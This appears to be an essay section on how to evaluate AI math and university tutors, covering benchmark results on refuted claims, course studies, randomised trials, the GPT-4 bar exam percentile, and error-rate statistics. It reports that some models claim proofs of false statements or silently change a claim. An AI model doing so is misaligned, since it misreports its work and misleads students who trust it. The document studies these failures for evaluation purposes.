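The best models have since improved a lot. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) run two monthly tests based on new research papers. ArXivMath tests final answers, and BrokenArXiv tests how a model responds when told to try to prove a claim that a recent paper has refuted. A reply gets 3 points for saying the claim is false, 2 for admitting that the proof is incomplete or that the model changed the claim, 1 for changing the claim without saying so, and 0 for claiming to have proved it. A model that always declined to answer would score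 66.7%.

| Model, October 2026 | Final answers correct | Score on false claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0% | 39.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 77.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 38.3% | 49.7% |

Anyone choosing a tutor by final answers alone would see little difference between Gemini 4 Argon and Opus 5.5. The editions average just over 50 questions, so a 3-point gap could easily be chance. But Argon scored 38 points lower than Opus on false claims. Even Kimi K3.1 Pro, which got far fewer final answers right, did better than Argon on false claims.

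GPT-6 Astra's results from August 2026 show how well a model can do. In 168 replies to false claims, it never claimed to have a proof. It said the claim was false in 77 replies and that it couldn't find a proof in the other 91. It also presented all 13 of its wrong final answers as guesses.

A wrong answer is much more useful to a student if it comes with a warning. A full test of how well a tutor expresses doubt should also count warnings on correct answers, since a tutor that calls everything a guess doesn't help students decide what to check. These problems were also research-level, and a model may be less likely to express doubt when it drops a minus sign in a routine exercise.

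### Tutors in university courses

Studies of university tutors have measured correctness, experts' preferences, students' satisfaction and learning, and good results on one don't guarantee good results on another.

The calculus study measured correctness and how well the replies suited the course. Of the answers, 75.3% were fully correct and another 12% were mostly correct. Instructors rated 36% of the replies as equal to or better than the course instructor's own. The study also surveyed students, but it didn't test whether they learned more.

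Nikolic and colleagues measured how accurate AI tutors were in conversation. Three research assistants played students on 35 topics in seven subjects, in sessions of at least 20 minutes. For each topic, they played an average student who got half the tutor's questions right and a struggling one who got them all wrong. They marked the tutor's accuracy from 0 to 4, where 3 meant a single minor error. The tutors mostly scored 3 or more in electrical engineering and mathematics but below 3 in mechanical engineering.

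A pilot for that study found that GPT-4 made fewer errors when the student's answers were correct. If this is still true of newer models, an exam score will overstate a tutor's accuracy with the students who most need help, because exams give the model clear questions rather than a student's confused attempt. However, the models date from 2024, and the researchers ran each session only once.

In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 professors of contract law answered a total of 40 typical student questions. They then made 2,918 comparisons between pairs of answers without knowing their source. When one answer came from a professor and the other from an AI system, they preferred the AI's about 75% of the time. They flagged 3.53% of the AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.06% of the professors'. The AI systems were the August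 2025 versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM.

This is strong evidence that the AI systems wrote good short answers, but the human baseline was modest. The professors aimed to spend no more than three minutes on each answer and did no research. Their individual rates of harmful answers ranged from 1% to almost 40%, so some were excellent tutors despite the group's average. The professors also tended to prefer answers with fewer questions and less step-by-step support, which suggests that experts' preferences may be a poor measure of teaching. Salinas and colleagues say they didn't measure learning.

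The study also suggests that course materials don't necessarily make a tutor better. NotebookLM had the casebook and Gemini did not, yet NotebookLM won only 42% of their direct comparisons on questions answerable from the casebook.

*Generative AI alone may not be enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a discrete mathematics course. One group of students received a proof-reviewing tutor and a chatbot after the first midterm, and the other group received them after the second. Among the 148 students analysed, the group with earlier access averaged 99.64% on homework between the midterms, and the other group averaged 96.55%. Exam scores didn't differ significantly.

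The homework result shows that the tutor helped students improve the work they handed in. It is weak evidence of learning, because students could get feedback on a proof and correct it before submitting. The proof reviewer also had the correct answers in its prompt, so we can learn little from the trial about whether the model could have solved the problems itself.

The tutor may still have helped. With about 74 students in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.46 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a smaller but worthwhile benefit.

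*An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering* (2026) reports that access to the tutor made no significant difference to students' marks in three open-book master's exams at Trinity College Dublin. Students still rated the tutor 4.22 out of 5 for usefulness. The exams tested whether having the tutor at hand raised marks, so they don't show whether earlier use had helped students learn.

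### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced this figure to people who had taken the exam in February in Illinois. Many of them had already failed in July, and they scored much lower than the usual candidates. Against other groups, the same GPT-4 score ranked far lower:

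| Comparison group | Overall percentile | Percentile on essays |
|---|---|---|
| July candidates | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

Martínez also questioned how OpenAI had graded the essays, so the score itself is uncertain. But the percentile would have been misleading even with perfect grading. Similarly, if the weakest students in a course drop out before the final, a model will rank lower than it would have against the full class.

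People can misjudge a tutor even from a fair percentile. A student who beats 90% of the class can usually also find a mistake in a classmate's work and notice when a question makes no sense, because people tend to develop these skills together. Gemini 4 Argon's October results show that a model can be strong in one of these skills and weak in another. The useful comparison for a tutor is with the help students would otherwise get, such as a teaching assistant, a textbook or a search engine.

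### What 95% means for a student

If a tutor is right 95% of the time, a student who asks it 40 independent questions will get two wrong answers on average. The chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, and about one student in three will get three or more. A class of 200 such students will get about 400 wrong answers in total.

| Accuracy | Average wrong answers in 40 | Chance of at least one |
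|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 99% |
| 95% | 2 | 87% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 33% |
| 99.9% | 0.04 | 4% |

A tutor would have to be right about 99.7% of the time for nine students in ten to ask 40 questions each without getting a wrong answer, and no ordinary exam can establish that level of accuracy. A model that gets 38 of 40 exam questions right scores 95%, but the Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from about 84% to 99%. A student who asks it 40 questions might therefore expect between fewer than one wrong answer and more than six.

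A student's questions usually aren't independent, either. Suppose a course has ten topics of equal weight, and the tutor answers every question correctly on nine of them but only half the questions on the tenth. Its exam score is 95%. A student who is stuck on the tenth topic and asks ten questions about it will get about five wrong answers, while many classmates get none.

Students may not notice an AI tutor's errors. Calculus instructors found that one AI tutor's errors were usually subtle, and 39% of the 105 students surveyed trusted its answers enough to use them without always checking.

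Warnings could help more than a small gain in accuracy. A tutor might flag 80% of its wrong answers as uncertain, along with 5% of its right ones. In 40 answers with two errors, it would flag about 3.5 on average (1.6 wrong and 1.9 right). If the student checks those and trusts the rest, the student will accept only 0.4 wrong answers on average, the same number as with a tutor that is 99% accurate and never gives a warning. This works only if the student has a way to check, such as a textbook or a teaching assistant.

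### Evidence that would support a claim of reliability

A department that wants to call a tutor reliable should first test it on a fresh exam and report the results by topic. It should then collect a random sample of real student questions, including muddled ones, and have instructors mark the tutor's replies separately for correctness and for how well they suit the course. *Leveraging RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Engineering Education* (2026), which describes a tutor for two engineering courses, similarly rates technical accuracy and relevance separately. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) lists other qualities worth marking, including whether the tutor locates a genuine mistake, whether it reveals the answer and whether the student can tell what to do next.

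The department also has to test the behaviours that an exam leaves out. It needs to count errors in both directions, because a tutor can do well on a one-sided test by always criticising, always refusing or never backing down:

| Situation | Failure to count | Opposite failure to count |
|---|---|---|
| A student's attempt contains an error | Tutor misses it or points to the wrong step | Tutor criticises a correct attempt |
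| A student asks for a hint | Reply gives away the solution | Reply is too vague to help |
| The course has its own rules | Tutor relies on a theorem not yet taught | Tutor rejects a step that the course allows |
| A student disputes an answer | Tutor abandons a correct answer | Tutor defends a wrong one |
| A student asks for a proof | Tutor "proves" a false statement | Tutor calls a true statement false |
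| The tutor may be wrong | Wrong answer comes without a warning | Correct answer comes with a needless warning |

A few examples in each row can reveal a bad tutor but can't show that a tutor is reliable. If experts find no serious errors in 300 randomly chosen replies, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 1%. If they find three, they would need a sample of about 775 replies to support the same claim.

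Showing that the tutor improves learning requires a randomised trial in which students later take an exam without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.2 standard deviations, the trial would need about 390 students in each group. Few graduate courses are close to that size, so the trial would have to run at several universities or over several years. A trial that runs over several years would need to use the same version of the tutor throughout.
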